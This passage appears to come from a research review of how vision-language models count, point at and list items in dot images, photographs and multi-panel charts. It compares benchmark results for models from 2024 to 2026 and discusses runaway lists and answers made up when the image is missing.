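Even Flash-Lite improved without the tags, reaching 58% accuracy on the same dot images when it reasoned step by step in text. On photographs, tags produced a gain clearly larger than chance only for Qwen3-VL-32B, whose accuracy rose from 65.6% to 78.9% on pictures of 2 to 10 objects. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the model's training included pointing and counting examples from PixMo, the collection that also supplied these test photographs. Practice with pointing may therefore explain the gain.

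A model may see objects even when its tags are imprecise. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 72% of the dot images correctly without tools, but its tags missed 78 of every 100 objects across the dot images and photographs. It seems to have had better information about the number of dots than it could express as coordinates, which fits the explanation of a faulty readout.

Such errors would matter less for large panels. In a figure with six columns, each panel takes up about 167 thousandths of the image's width, so a point 40 thousandths from the panel's centre would still be in the correct panel. The same error could be serious for a single anomalous point on a line.

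The order of counting also mattered. Flash-Lite gave the same total from both starting corners for 44% of the dot images, compared with 65% when it used the same order twice. Part of this gap was due to the reverse order being harder, but a gap of about 10 percentage points remained when the researchers instead rotated the image and kept the normal reading order. Poor vision alone should not produce this remaining gap, because a rotated image contains the same dots. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed almost no effect.

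### When the marks run on

The tagging experiment also produced runaway lists, even from a model that counted most images correctly. On the full set of 272 dot images, tags raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy from 60.7% to 68.0%, but its average error rose from 1.6 to 17.5 dots. Jia and colleagues attribute the larger error to occasional runaway sequences of coordinates. Faulty replies often continued an evenly spaced sequence past the edge of the image, much as LLaVA-NeXT-8B continued its list in steps of three.

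In one test, the researchers interrupted the list by allowing only one tag at a time and showing the model the updated image before it placed the next. Flash-Lite's invented entries fell from 21.6 to 6.1 per 100 dots, as the momentum view predicts. However, its omissions rose from 14.6 to 43.6 because it often stopped too early, and its accuracy changed little. Seeing the image repeatedly may also have helped, so the interruption may not explain the whole drop in invented entries.

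Extra instructions could also lower accuracy. The standard prompt included an instruction to check for missed objects and duplicates after each round of tags. Removing this instruction raised Flash-Lite's accuracy from 39.9% to 45.5% on a mixed set of dots and photographs. The instruction seems to have made the model guess a new total instead of looking again.

### Help from a detector

If poor vision is the main cause, a program that finds the objects should help more than any change in procedure. In *GroundCount*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this with YOLOv13x, which detects objects in photographs. They turned its results into a list with entries such as "person 1 lower-left: 0.92", where the last number is the detector's confidence, and added the list to the prompt.

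Five small VLMs then answered yes-or-no questions such as "Are there 2 bowls in the image?". Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Model | Without the detector's list | With the detector's list |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ovis2.5-2B | 74.7% | 81.3% |
| R-4B | 73.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 69.4% | 75.6% |
| Molmo2-4B | 67.4% | 74.9% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 64.0% | 62.5% |

The detector alone was right 72.8% of the time, more often than three of the unaided models. Four models did better with the detector's list than the detector did alone, so they evidently contributed something beyond the list. But because the detector often made mistakes, the test does not show how well the models would do with perfect information about the objects.

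InternVL3.5-1B got worse with the full list, apparently because of the list's format. Removing either the confidence scores or the positions raised its accuracy to about 67%, above its unaided score.

False detections reduced accuracy more. When Chen and colleagues lowered the detector's confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, the list included more objects that were not in the image. Molmo2-4B's accuracy fell by 16.9 percentage points, and every other model also lost accuracy. The models often answered from an invented list in the prompt rather than from the image.

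A good list could also prevent loops. In one example, Qwen3-VL-2B could not find a partly hidden bowl and kept rechecking the image in its reasoning. With the detector's list, it found the bowl and answered. Ovis2.5-2B's average response time fell from 10.0 to 7.8 seconds with the list. Uncertainty about the image seems to have triggered the repetition in these cases, so poor vision and momentum may together cause loops.

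The researchers also fed the detector's internal vectors into Ovis2.5-2B's visual vectors. After further training, this raised the model's accuracy to at most 78.0%, compared with 81.3% for the text list. The model may be better at using information in words than in vectors, as the readout view suggests, but longer training might have narrowed the gap.

### From dots and photographs to charts

Dots and coloured shapes are easier to pick out than anomalies in a chart. A dot stands out from a white background, while a triangle wave among sine waves differs only in the shape of its line. Counting tests also require a simple judgement about each object, whereas to produce an index list the model has to compare each panel with the others and decide whether it is unusual.

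Niu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *ChartREG++* (they are not the Niu team that tested prompts for time series). They asked models to locate every chart element that matched a description, for example of its value, colour or label. The test has about 3,400 descriptions for 850 charts, with an average of 9.7 matching elements.

The best model's F1 for pointing was 33.4% on one set of charts and 45.2% on the other. Gemini 3 Pro scored 33.4% and 37.0%, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 8.5% and 10.3%. The near-perfect pointing on coloured shapes does not carry over to charts like these.

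The researchers then used a separate program to outline and number the elements, so the VLM only had to list the numbers of the ones that matched, without finding the elements itself. With perfect outlines of every element of the right type, Qwen3-VL-8B reached an F1 of about 68% on both sets. Points and outlines have different scoring rules, so the size of the gain is inexact, but it is large enough to suggest that finding the elements is a major difficulty in charts.

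The model still made many errors when given perfect outlines. It may have misjudged which elements matched, misread the number labels or written the wrong numbers. The test cannot separate these causes, but it shows that failure to locate the elements was not the only problem.

Training also seems to matter for charts. In examples from *ChartPoint* (2025), GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did not provide the requested boxes around their evidence. A model trained to provide these boxes did so, and it read values more accurately from charts with few printed numbers.

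The results on dots and photographs are therefore a poor guide to how much pointing or a detector would improve index lists for charts, and they probably understate the importance of vision. They are more informative about the writing process, because a model can repeat "X" or extend a sequence of coordinates for any kind of picture.

### What happens without the image

No known study has replaced a chart with a blank image and then asked for an index list. In a related experiment, Alghisi and colleagues gave their trained models a black image and the correct coordinates of the shapes. Accuracy changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, but it fell by 82 to 94 points when they removed one coordinate. The models took the total from the text and made almost no use of the image at that stage. Because the models received the coordinates, the experiment does not show whether they would invent them.

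Other studies show that models often answer questions about images they do not have. *Mirage Probes* (2026) credits Asadi and colleagues with the term "mirage" for a confident answer of this kind. In *To See or To Please* (2026), Hong and Quan tested nine open models with blank images, using 9,000 model-question pairs. The model refused to answer in 48% of them. In another 28%, its internal signals showed that the missing image had registered and mattered, but it made up an answer anyway.

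Qwen3-VL models refused to answer in 93% to 98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B gave an answer in 72%. Whether a model invents an answer when it has no visual information therefore depends on how it has learned to respond in that situation.

Frontier models can invent evidence too. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's score on 522 visual tasks fell from 53.6% to 6.6% without the images or other media. When asked whether a musician could reach out and touch the director, it answered that the director was too far away, although it had seen neither.

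A correct answer without the image can also come from clues in the question. *Charts Are Beyond Pixels* (2026) removed the charts from 727 multiple-choice questions. Seven models still correctly answered 78% to 92% of the questions about the roles of chart elements. On another type of question, InternVL3-8B did better without the chart (67.7%) than with it (56.3%). Index lists would make a cleaner test because they are much harder to guess.

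Models may also be more willing to decline such a request. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that models were most likely to say they needed the image when asked about a document or text in a scene. A question about panel numbers similarly contains little information about the image.

The closest test with charts, *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, blurred only one detail in each scientific figure, a label that could not be inferred from the rest of the figure. When asked about the blurred label, GPT-5.2 made up an answer in 96% of cases. In one case, it answered "Customer Support" when the label was "Academic Funding". Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71% of cases.

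The form of the request also mattered. GPT-5.2 mentioned the unreadable label in 23% of its general descriptions but expressed uncertainty in only 8% of its answers to direct questions. The blurred image was the same, so the direct question seems to have made a definite answer more likely. A prompt that asks for a list of panels could have the same effect.

### What happens when the prompt states the range

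Niu, Habault and colleagues stated the range in their time-series tests, and at least one model still exceeded it, but they ran no comparison without stating it. In their pointing experiments, Alghisi and colleagues asked the untrained models for coordinates between 0 and 100, but most of Qwen2.5-VL 7B's coordinates were outside the valid range. After training, at most 0.2% of any model's coordinates were out of range.

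Some out-of-range numbers may be in the wrong units. The test images were 672 pixels wide, so a model that answered in pixels would often give numbers above 100. In a pilot test, Jia and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for pixel coordinates, but it used its usual scale of 0 to 1,000 and repeated the same misplaced points four times. An index list could have the same problem if a model gave a position on the horizontal axis instead of a panel number.

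### The missing chart experiment

A direct test could start with the 36-panel figures from the anomaly benchmark and change one thing at a time. The control should be a figure with 36 ordinary panels, for which the correct answer is an empty list. A blank image could be another condition, but it is a weaker control because it is so unusual that a model might refuse for that reason alone.

In a test with medical questions, *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) replaced each image with three unrelated photographs in turn and checked whether the answer changed. For charts, moving the odd panels would serve the same purpose.

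The four views would expect roughly these results:

| Change | The model does not see the items | The readout is faulty | The list has its own momentum | The prompt causes the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only ordinary panels | Similar lists | More empty lists | Regular lists still run on | Similar lists, often close to the sample answer |
| Move the odd panels | Little change | The list changes but still contains errors | At most the first few entries change | Little change |
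| Enlarge the figure | Much better lists | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| State that the panels run from 0 to 35 | Wrong panels, but in range | Wrong panels, but in range | Some lists still pass 35 | Few out-of-range entries |
| Remove the sample answer | Still wrong | Still wrong | Fewer lists in steps of three | Fewer lists that copy or extend it |

No single row separates all four explanations. For example, a model that gives similar lists for ordinary and odd panels might not see the difference, or it might be following the prompt. Enlarging the figure and removing the sample answer would help decide between these two explanations.

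To test momentum further, researchers can write the first few entries of an open model's list and let the model continue. If momentum is the cause, a list that starts with "[0, 1, 2" should often become long, while one that starts with "[8, 21" should usually end soon, even for the same figure. A model that still uses the image should stop or break the sequence when the next panels are ordinary.

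The researchers would have to repeat every condition several times to allow for random variation. They should also report each model separately, because an average over models as different as Qwen3-VL and Pixtral-12B would not describe either one accurately.

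## Whether newer models have outgrown the failure

The two printed runaway lists came from LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a small model from 2024. Runaway lists may have been a defect of small models of that time that later generations have largely overcome. Or the same weakness may persist in a less obvious form, as short, correctly formatted lists that name the wrong items.

Newer models seem to have partly outgrown the failure. Those from the leading companies rarely give an unreadable answer, and some can list items in a simple grid perfectly. But well-formed wrong answers were still common in 2025 models on harder charts and on questions with no valid answer, and some 2026 models have similar problems. No known study has given the 36-panel task to a model from late 2026, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

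### Correct tables with wrong values

He, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, tested whether VLMs can turn a picture of a chart back into a table of data. They first gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, 200 bar, line and pie charts without telling it how many rows or columns each table should have. The model nearly always got these numbers right, and it produced the correct table structure for 194 charts (97%). It added rows or columns to four tables, misinterpreted a row or column in two, and left nothing out.

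The values inside the tables were less reliable. On another 50 charts, the average error was 1.3% when the values were printed on the chart and 7.2% when they were not. The errors were about the same when the researchers asked for one value at a time (1.8% and 7.4%), so writing a whole table did not make this model less accurate. A reader can easily see that a row is missing, but would have trouble noticing that the table lists 46 for a bar with a value of 50.

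The main test used 3,600 charts without printed values, with about nine values per chart on average. He and colleagues measured the error of each value relative to the largest value in the chart:

|predicted value − true value| / largest true value

If the tallest bar is 200, for example, an error of 10 counts as 5%. Unreadable tables and tables of the wrong shape count as 100% error.

| Model | Year | Usable tables | Average error |
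|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 2024 | 66.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 99.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2025 | 89.6% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2025 | 99.3% | 9.1% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 2025 | 98.7% | 11.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 2025 | 74.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 99.7% | 6.7% |

LLaVA-1.6 is another name for LLaVA-NeXT, but this version uses a different language model from the one that counted to 997. It failed to produce a usable table for a third of the charts. The average error in its usable tables must have been more than 50%, so better formatting alone would not have made its answers reliable.

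Formatting problems did not disappear with newer or larger models. InternVL3.5-14B failed on a quarter of the charts, while the smaller 4B version failed on only about 1%. As early as 2024, GPT-4o had almost perfect formatting but gave many inaccurate values.

This test provides little evidence about runaway lists, because each prompt included a table with blanks for the values, which set the length of the answer in advance. But some errors looked like a milder form of momentum. When a line rose or fell suddenly, models often repeated the same value or gave values that followed a smoother trend, and a bar of zero height could cause errors in the values after it. Values near the end of the answer also tended to be less accurate. He and colleagues suggest that the models rely partly on the values they have already written, so errors build up.

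### Listing cells in a grid

*The Percept-V Challenge* (Ghosh, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) includes a task that is much closer to an index list. The model has to list the coordinates of every cell that contains a green circle in a grid of coloured circles, rectangles and triangles with numbered rows and columns. The 200 images span 20 levels of difficulty, based on features such as the number of objects and the size of the grid.

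The next table shows the share of images for which each model gave the correct answer. In the second task, the model had to list the numbers written on circles and ignore those on other shapes. The last column covers all 30 tasks in the benchmark.

| Model | Year | Cells with a green circle | Numbers on circles | All tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 16.0% | 12.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2025 | 7.0% | 8.0% | 18.1% |
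| o4-mini | 2025 | 100% | 75.5% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 92.5% | 88.5% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2025 | 100% | 81.5% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 2025 | 88.5% | 49.5% | 34.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 91.5% | 84.0% | 66.9% |

GPT-4o made no formatting errors in the whole benchmark, so it must have given a well-formed wrong list for 84% of the green-circle images. Because a leading model already produced short, tidy, wrong lists in 2024, such lists are not just what remained after developers fixed runaway lists. A year later, two of OpenAI's smaller models made no mistakes on the same task.

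Reasoning before answering probably helped. All five models that scored above 85% on green circles can reason first, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B do not. Model size matters less here, since Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking is small.

But this task is easier than finding odd panels. The image shows the row and column numbers, and a green circle is easy to recognise without comparing it with every other cell. Models did much worse when the items were harder to tell apart. In one task, they had to write "yes" or "no" for each of 20 named colours, depending on whether that colour appeared in the image. The best model got the whole list right 5.5% of the time. On a sample of these questions, people scored 90% and the best model 6.67%.

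That score is low partly because the list is long. If a model judged each colour correctly 86% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 20 right in 0.86²⁰ ≈ 5% of cases. Most entries in a wrong list can therefore be correct.

Doubling the width and height of the images raised GPT-5-mini's average across the skills tested only from 54.8% to 55.6%, while halving them lowered it to 41.2%. The original images were evidently large enough for most of what the model could do.

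### Counts and lists that disagree

Scatter plots can test both counting and locating. In *Benchmark It Yourself (BIY)*, Palmeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2025) tested models from OpenAI and Google on 1,725 plots in July and August 2025. Each plot had zero to six clusters of points, and some also had a few outliers.

Several models counted the clusters correctly more than 90% of the time when the prompt included worked examples. On the standard plot design, OpenAI's o3 reached 99.13%. Locating the clusters was much harder. No model found more than 25% of them, whether it had to draw a box around each cluster or mark its centre. With examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 65.01% of the outliers, but the other models' precision and recall on outliers were near or below 50%.

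These scores overstate the difficulty for index lists, because the test required each point to lie within 10 pixels of the true position in an image about 600 pixels wide, while an index list only requires the point to fall in the right panel. With a looser rule for boxes, o3's recall rose to 50.26%.

The researchers also compared each model's count with the number of items in its own list for the same plot, which doesn't depend on the pixel limit. On average, the two numbers matched in only 61.4% of plots for clusters and 57.7% for outliers. Whenever they differed, at least one answer must have been wrong. When given several examples, o3 and GPT-4.1 each gave matching numbers of clusters in more than 90% of plots.

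Very high counts were not limited to small models of 2024. When o4-mini counted outliers in plots that had few of them, its average error was 18.54, compared with 0.29 for GPT-4o when it was given several examples. o4-mini's average does not show whether it was often wrong by a moderate amount or occasionally wrong by hundreds.

Models also invented clusters in plots that had none. When the correct answer was an empty list of cluster centres, the accuracy of five of OpenAI's seven models fell as low as 0% with one worked example or none. The prompt showed a sample answer with two centres and did not mention that the list could be empty. With several examples, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly gave an empty list at least 98% of the time. A cloud of random points can reasonably look like one cluster, so the examples may have taught the models what counted as a cluster as well as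 that the list could be empty.

Examples do not always help, though. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, one worked example lowered GPT-4o's average accuracy across skills from 29.3% to 17.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 52.3% to 44.4%. With three examples, Gemini's accuracy fell to 21.5%. The models often mixed details from an example into their answer about the new image, similar to how LLaVA-NeXT-8B seems to have continued the sample answer in its prompt.

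### Multi-panel figures in 2026

In *Do you "see" what I "see"?* (October 2026), Evans, Naiman and colleagues tested newer models on scientific figures with several panels. They generated 200 figures containing line plots, histograms, scatter plots and contour plots. About 41% of the figures in their data set have more than one panel. The models tested were cheaper ones from the GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.5 families, some with extra reasoning.

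The models could usually count the panels. Among the cheapest versions, Gemini's counts followed the true number most closely, while GPT's tended to be slightly too high. The versions with more reasoning performed about equally well. If LLaVA-NeXT-8B counted to 997 partly because it lacked an accurate count of the panels, these newer models should be less likely to do so.

The models had more trouble with details inside the panels. All of them counted histogram bars well when there were few, but tended to undercount as the number of bars grew. GPT and Claude also became less accurate at identifying plot types as the number of panels grew, although Gemini and the most capable GPT version stayed fairly stable.

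Of the answers collected, 99.6% were in a usable form. The other 130 were too few to change the results much, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. The models' remaining errors were therefore mostly in readable answers. The questions asked for counts, labels, averages and trends, but none required a model to compare all the panels and list the unusual ones, so the good panel counts do not show that these models could solve the 36-panel task.

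### Questions without a valid answer

A request for odd panels assumes that there are some, which may be false. *CHARTHAL* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests how models respond when a question does not fit the chart. It has 1,062 questions about charts from scientific papers, which o4-mini drafted and people checked. Some questions ask for information that the chart does not contain, and others assume something that the chart contradicts. In both cases, the correct response is to point out the problem.

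The table shows the share of answers without a hallucination, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | Year | Ordinary questions | Information absent | False assumption |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 54.0% | 36.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2025 | 50.6% | 69.8% | 19.1% |
| o4-mini | 2025 | 67.4% | 12.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 58.6% | 52.6% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2025 | 79.9% | 16.0% | 9.1% |
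| GPT-5 | 2025 | 67.8% | 30.8% | 16.7% |

Most models invented an answer far more often than they recognised the problem. Better chart reading did not prevent this. GPT-5-mini scored highest on ordinary questions but handled only 16.0% of the questions about absent information correctly. GPT-5 did worse on those questions than GPT-4o, which was about a year older. More reasoning raised GPT-5's overall score only from 34.4% to 34.5%.

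This is the clearest evidence that the failure can persist in a tidier form, at least up to 2025, and it may have continued into 2026 for some models. In the blurred-label test described earlier, GPT-5.2 almost always made up the missing label, while Gemini 3.1 Pro usually expressed uncertainty. The VisualTimeAnomaly prompt at least tells models that they may return an empty list, which should make it easier to avoid making up entries.

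### Counting and pointing in newer models

The gap between models has become very wide. In their October 2026 study, Jia and colleagues measured each model's counting range, the largest number of dots up to which it gave the exact total at least 80% of the time. They also tested the models on photographs of 8 to 80 objects. The models had no marking tools in either test.

| Model | Counting range (dots) | Exact counts in photographs |
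|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 12% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 14% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 22% |

(The ranges are rough. Gemini 3.1 Pro's could be anywhere from 50 to 200.)

The models of 2024 could not have counted 150 dots exactly, and some could not reliably count the rows and columns of a small grid. But even the best models still struggle to count objects in photographs, and their accuracy fell to about 20% with 61 to 80 objects.

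How a model counts also affects its accuracy. The researchers examined 30 answers in which Gemini 3.7 Flash reasoned step by step about images of at least 80 dots. In six, it tallied the dots row by row, and all six totals were exact. In the other 24, it estimated the number of dots in each region of the image and added up the estimates, and only eight of those totals were correct. A long answer can therefore rely on estimates instead of a careful count.

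*OpenVLHarness* (October 2026) describes exact counting above 100 objects as "essentially unsolved" for every version of the tool-using system it tests. It also notes that most counting benchmarks contain few objects, so a high overall score may not show much about how well a model handles crowded images. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been able to count so many of the dots in Jia and colleagues' test because they were plain black discs on white.

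Pointing has improved quickly too. *PointerBench* (2026) tests whether models can locate small targets on computer screens. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 23.0%, while two 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, scored 77.7% and 83.2%. Palmeiro and colleagues reported low scores for locating clusters, but they tested mid-2025 models, so those scores are probably out of date as well.

Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 3.1% on PointerBench, even though it was the most precise model at placing tags on dots. The likely reason is that the benchmark used the model's raw answers without converting them from Gemini's own coordinate scale.

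### Models that crop images and run code

Some newer models can inspect an image while they answer. Most of the six open models in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) use a fixed tool that crops and enlarges part of the image. One, Thyme, writes Python code to do the same. The tools in Anthropic's chart tests include a cropping tool and a Python environment with image-processing software, according to *Section 6*, an online summary of one of the company's earlier system cards.

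Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 capabilities* gives the following results for Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, on two sets of questions about charts and scientific figures.

| Test | Mythos Preview, no tools | Mythos Preview, tools | Mythos 5, no tools | Mythos 5, tools |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
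| ChartMuseum | 80.7% | 92.2% | 85.9% | 93.2% |
| FigQA | 82.4% | 89.3% | 88.9% | 90.7% |

The tools helped the older model, Mythos Preview, more than Mythos 5, and with them the two models scored almost the same. One explanation is that Mythos 5 can directly detect details that Mythos Preview had to enlarge or measure. Tools made little difference on ChartQAPro, a third chart test, where Mythos 5's scores with and without them differed by 1.3 percentage points.

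The most recent results come from Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA*, published on November 6, 2026. It gave models code execution and image-inspection tools for 161 tasks involving scientific images, and ran each task three times. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, at 64%, and answered 103 tasks correctly in all three runs, two more than GPT-6 Astra.

Models often got questions wrong even after inspecting the images at length. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, but their scores were almost equal, at 60% and 59%. The leading models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once, and the best of them stood out by repeating correct answers more consistently.

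None of these tests requires an index list, but code could prevent runaway lists, which closer inspection cannot do. A model could write a program that cuts the 36-panel figure into panels, compares their curves and prints the numbers of those that differ from the rest. If the program checks each panel once, it cannot print 400 or continue to 997. It could still print the wrong numbers if the model miscounted the columns or chose a poor way to compare the curves.
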